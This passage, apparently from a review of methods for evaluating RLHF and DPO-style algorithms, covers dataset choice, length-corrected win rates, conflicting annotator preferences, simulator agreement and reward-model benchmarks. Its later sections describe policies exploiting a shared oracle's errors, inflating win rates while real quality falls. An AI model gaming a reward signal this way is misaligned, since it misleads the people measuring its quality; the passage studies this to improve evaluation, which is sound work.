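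The gap between the best and worst of 14 datasets is more than ten times the average difference between two algorithms, but the two figures are not comparable, because testing 14 algorithms would also have produced a wider range. Safety scores account for much of the range between datasets. Training on Arena's 2024 votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Without safety, the range across datasets shrinks from 9.5 points to 5.5, and the model trained on Arena votes is slightly better than the starting model.

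PPO and DPO differed little on average but more in some areas. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.5 points worse at truthfulness, so a team that tested only coding would have recommended a different algorithm from one that tested only truthfulness.

The newer results from Melikidze and colleagues do not support a general rule that data matter more than the algorithm. Switching from random pairs to DRTS pairs with DPO added 0.081 to the average, while switching from DPO to SimPO with random pairs added 0.120. Without AlpacaEval 2, the order reverses, with DRTS pairs adding 0.047 and SimPO adding 0.021. It makes sense to test the leading algorithms on at least two datasets and to report each benchmark separately, because an average can hide that one benchmark decided the result.

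### Stanford Human Preferences and response length

Some datasets are poorly suited to comparing algorithms because no algorithm learns much from them. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared reinforcement learning from human labels with learning from AI labels. They also tried Stanford Human Preferences, a set of Reddit comments with preferences inferred from votes. After they corrected for response length, neither method meaningfully improved on the starting policy.

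Ivison and colleagues got a similar result with a different algorithm and a later version of the dataset. Training on 500,000 of its pairs raised their average score from 56.8 to 56.9. If two online algorithms tie on this dataset, it is most likely because the data has nothing useful for either to learn.

The length correction also matters outside Reddit data. Lee and colleagues asked people to compare responses from two policies, then fitted a logistic regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the response lengths. The corrected win rate is the regression's prediction for two responses of equal length. The table shows how often people preferred each trained policy to the starting policy.

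| Task and training labels | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human labels | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries, labels from a large model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries, labels from a model the size of the policy | 68% | 59% |
| Helpful dialogue, human labels | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue, labels from a large model | 63% | 61% |

On summaries, the first two trained policies wrote responses about 23% longer than the starting policy's, and length accounts for more than half of the amount by which their win rates exceed 50%. It accounts for much less in dialogue. Correcting for length also removed the large labelling model's apparent 3-point advantage over the small one on summaries.

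Lee and colleagues warn that the correction is only as accurate as the regression. The correction could also remove part of a real improvement, since a longer summary may be better because it contains more of the original post.

### Datasets that reward opposite traits

An algorithm can learn a lot from each of two datasets but learn opposite things from them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding the traits that preference labels reward without deciding in advance what to look for. They subtracted one response's embedding from the other's and trained a network to represent each difference using about four of 32 features. They had a language model describe each feature in words, then used a regression to measure how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred over another of equal length.

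They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. To compare datasets directly, they also had a language model check 10,000 pairs from each for the same traits. Some preferences were widely shared, such as the preference for direct, concrete answers. Others changed direction:

- Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF.
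- An informal tone was an advantage on Arena. In PRISM, it was the most heavily penalised of all the traits they compared.
- A critical stance that stressed harms did well on Reddit and badly in Community Alignment.
- Refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate on Arena by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14.

Suppose two algorithms, A and B, produce equally good policies, except that A's responses are informal on 40% of prompts. If informality raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points with one group of annotators and lowers it by 10 with another, A beats B 54% to 46% with the first group and loses by the same margin with the second. Both experiments could be free of mistakes, and running more seeds would make each result more certain without resolving the disagreement.

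The features are only correlated with annotators' choices, and the datasets also have different prompts and responses. In Community Alignment, for example, mentioning sustainability was associated with a predicted win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that the annotators were mostly rejecting an irrelevant topic rather than objecting to sustainability itself, since 75% of them described their politics as centre or left. The same annotators might well prefer answers that mention sustainability when the question is about energy policy.

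An experimenter therefore has to decide which question a second dataset is meant to answer. Testing whether an algorithm is good at learning preferences in general requires training it again with an oracle fitted to the second dataset. Scoring the policy trained on Arena's preferences with an HH-RLHF oracle would instead measure how well that policy satisfies HH-RLHF's preferences. The algorithm that learned Arena's preferences best could then rank last because it learned them so well.

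Human votes alone do not settle such conflicts. Movva and colleagues reversed the Arena votes that favoured unsafe answers over refusals and recalculated the ratings of 30 models. Sixteen ratings changed by at least 50 points. A 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time, so these changes were far larger than the usual difference between two online algorithms.

### Do simulated and human rankings agree?

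*AlpacaFarm* tested directly whether a simulator ranks methods as people do. It compared methods trained on simulated labels and scored by the simulator with the same methods trained on human labels and scored by crowdworkers. The table gives win rates against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 instructions. The two supervised models use no preference labels, so only their scoring differs.

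| Method | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 responses | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on best-of-$n$ responses | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised model, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Supervised model, 10,000 examples (starting policy) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.94. The usually quoted figure of 0.98 also includes models the team did not train, such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA. Those are easy to rank, so 0.94 is more relevant, though it is based on only six systems. The four systems that learn from preferences came in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

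This is good evidence that a simulator can distinguish methods that are several points apart, but online algorithms are often closer than that. Even PPO's 4.4-point lead over best-of-1,024 with human judges is less than two standard errors, if the errors in the two win rates are independent. DPO tied with PPO in the simulator but was not tested with human judges. The starting policy wrote all the labeled responses in advance, so the experiment did not include an algorithm that chooses what to label.

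The simulator's design also mattered. It combined 13 annotators, made by varying the language model and the instructions, and reversed 25% of the training labels at random. The team also tried a single GPT-4 annotator, which agreed with people more often. With that annotator, over-optimisation disappeared and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, the reverse of the human result. This is probably because GPT-4's labels varied much less than people's, which made them easier for a reward model to learn. An experimenter should therefore check both that an oracle agrees with human labels and that its own labels are about as variable as people's.

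The simulator ranked the methods correctly, but its labels were poor for training. When people judged the outputs, PPO trained on those labels won 43% of the time against Davinci003, compared with 44% for the starting policy. PPO trained on the single GPT-4 annotator's labels won 50%, and PPO trained on human labels won 55%. Human judges can therefore see no improvement in policies trained in simulation even when the simulator ranks the methods correctly.

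### 12,190 votes on nine reward models

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes to validate a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. They wanted to know which tests of a reward model predict the quality of the policy it trains:

1. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each of nine reward models scored all the responses. The top-scoring response became the preferred one in a pair, with a lower-ranked response as the rejected one.
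3. The researchers trained a copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs with DPO.
4. Visitors to Arena voted on responses from the nine trained models and three untrained ones over six days in September 2024.

The best of the nine had an Arena rating of 1216, compared with 1178 for the model they all started from. Four of the nine rated below the starting model, at 1172 to 1176, but the confidence intervals overlap, so training may have made no difference for these four. One of them was trained with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which is also the oracle in the AERO experiments. A higher win rate according to this oracle may therefore not mean that people prefer the responses. AERO's ranking could still be correct, for the same reason that the AlpacaFarm simulator could rank methods correctly.

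Accuracy on human preference pairs was the best predictor of a trained model's rating. The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave most weight to the reward model's weakest categories. Scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated negatively with the ratings. These correlations should be treated with caution because Frick and colleagues examined dozens of measures on only nine models. With nine models, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation stronger than 0.67, positive or negative, about 5% of the time.

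Two other experiments suggest that higher accuracy doesn't always lead to better policies. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on AI labels generated with different instructions. The models' accuracies on held-out human preferences were 77.9% and 74.2%, yet people preferred the policy trained with the less accurate model 59% of the time. Melikidze and colleagues replaced their judge, which scored 0.744 on RewardBench 2, with a reward model that scored 0.839, and got significantly worse policies.

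Frick and colleagues' experiment ranks reward models while holding the algorithm fixed. Comparing online algorithms requires holding the oracle fixed and changing the algorithm, so none of the 12,190 votes is direct evidence about how those algorithms compare. They limit their conclusions to one base model and offline DPO, and say that an online algorithm such as PPO might need different qualities in a reward model. For online work, the experiment is most useful as a guide to choosing an oracle.

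### When one oracle both trains and scores

In many comparisons, the same oracle supplies the training labels and calculates the final win rates. Asghari and colleagues did this with their simulator, as did Zhang and colleagues in their test of DEPO. This prevents an algorithm from losing merely because the training labels and the evaluation reflect different preferences, but it also means that any mistake the policy learns from the oracle counts as an improvement.

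Suppose that an oracle's score for a response is $r + e$, where $r$ is the value that people place on it and $e$ is the oracle's error. Two algorithms improve on the starting policy by these amounts:

| | Gain in $r$ | Gain in $e$ | Win rate, same oracle | Win rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 69% | 57% |
| Algorithm B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 65% | 62% |

The shared oracle ranks A above B, but people would reverse the order. If both algorithms had got the same proportion of their gains from the oracle's errors, the oracle would have exaggerated both results without changing their order. The risk of a wrong ranking is greatest when one algorithm searches harder than the other or moves further from the responses used to fit the oracle, because that algorithm has more opportunity to find errors.

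Oh and colleagues used the same oracle to label and to score, and also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. With their weakest oracle, win rates on the harmlessness prompts often exceeded 90%, while benchmark accuracy could fall by more than 10 percentage points. Anyone looking only at the win rates would have thought training had gone extremely well. With a stronger reward model as the oracle, win rates were 50% to 60%.

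### A second oracle and a small human test

The easiest remedy is to save the final responses and score them again with a second oracle, which requires no more policy training. The second oracle should have learned the same preferences as the first but make different mistakes. One way to get this is to split a dataset's labels in half, with all labels from the same conversation in the same half, and train a model from a different family on each half. If the algorithms' ranking changes under the second oracle, at least one of them was probably exploiting the first oracle's errors.

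Two oracles can still share a bias, most commonly one toward longer responses. The experimenter should therefore report average response lengths and a length-corrected win rate alongside the raw one. A few benchmarks with fixed answers are also worth running. They would have revealed the collapse that Oh and colleagues found, though they don't measure which policy people prefer.

The last check is to have people judge the responses. In the main tests of AERO, DEPO, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, ActiveUltraFeedback and *Random Is Hard to Beat*, models produced both the labels and the scores. A small human test would strengthen any of these and need not be expensive. In AlpacaFarm, human evaluation of one model on 805 instructions cost \$242, or about 30 cents per comparison. At that price, the 2,400 comparisons needed to distinguish a win rate of 52% from 50% would cost about \$720.

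Human judges should compare the two leading policies directly. Comparing each with a common baseline would take nearly four times as many judgements to measure the difference equally well, if the errors are independent. Including policies from several seeds also keeps the result from depending on one lucky run. Showing judges only the pairs on which the two oracles disagree would save money, but it would hide any bias that the oracles share.

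This test shows whether people agree with the oracle about policies trained on the oracle's labels. To find out whether the same algorithm would win with human labels, the policies must be trained on human labels. Two algorithms with three seeds each and 5,000 labels per run would need 30,000 labels, or about \$9,000 at the AlpacaFarm price. An experiment of that size can detect a tenfold saving in labels, but probably not a saving of 10%.
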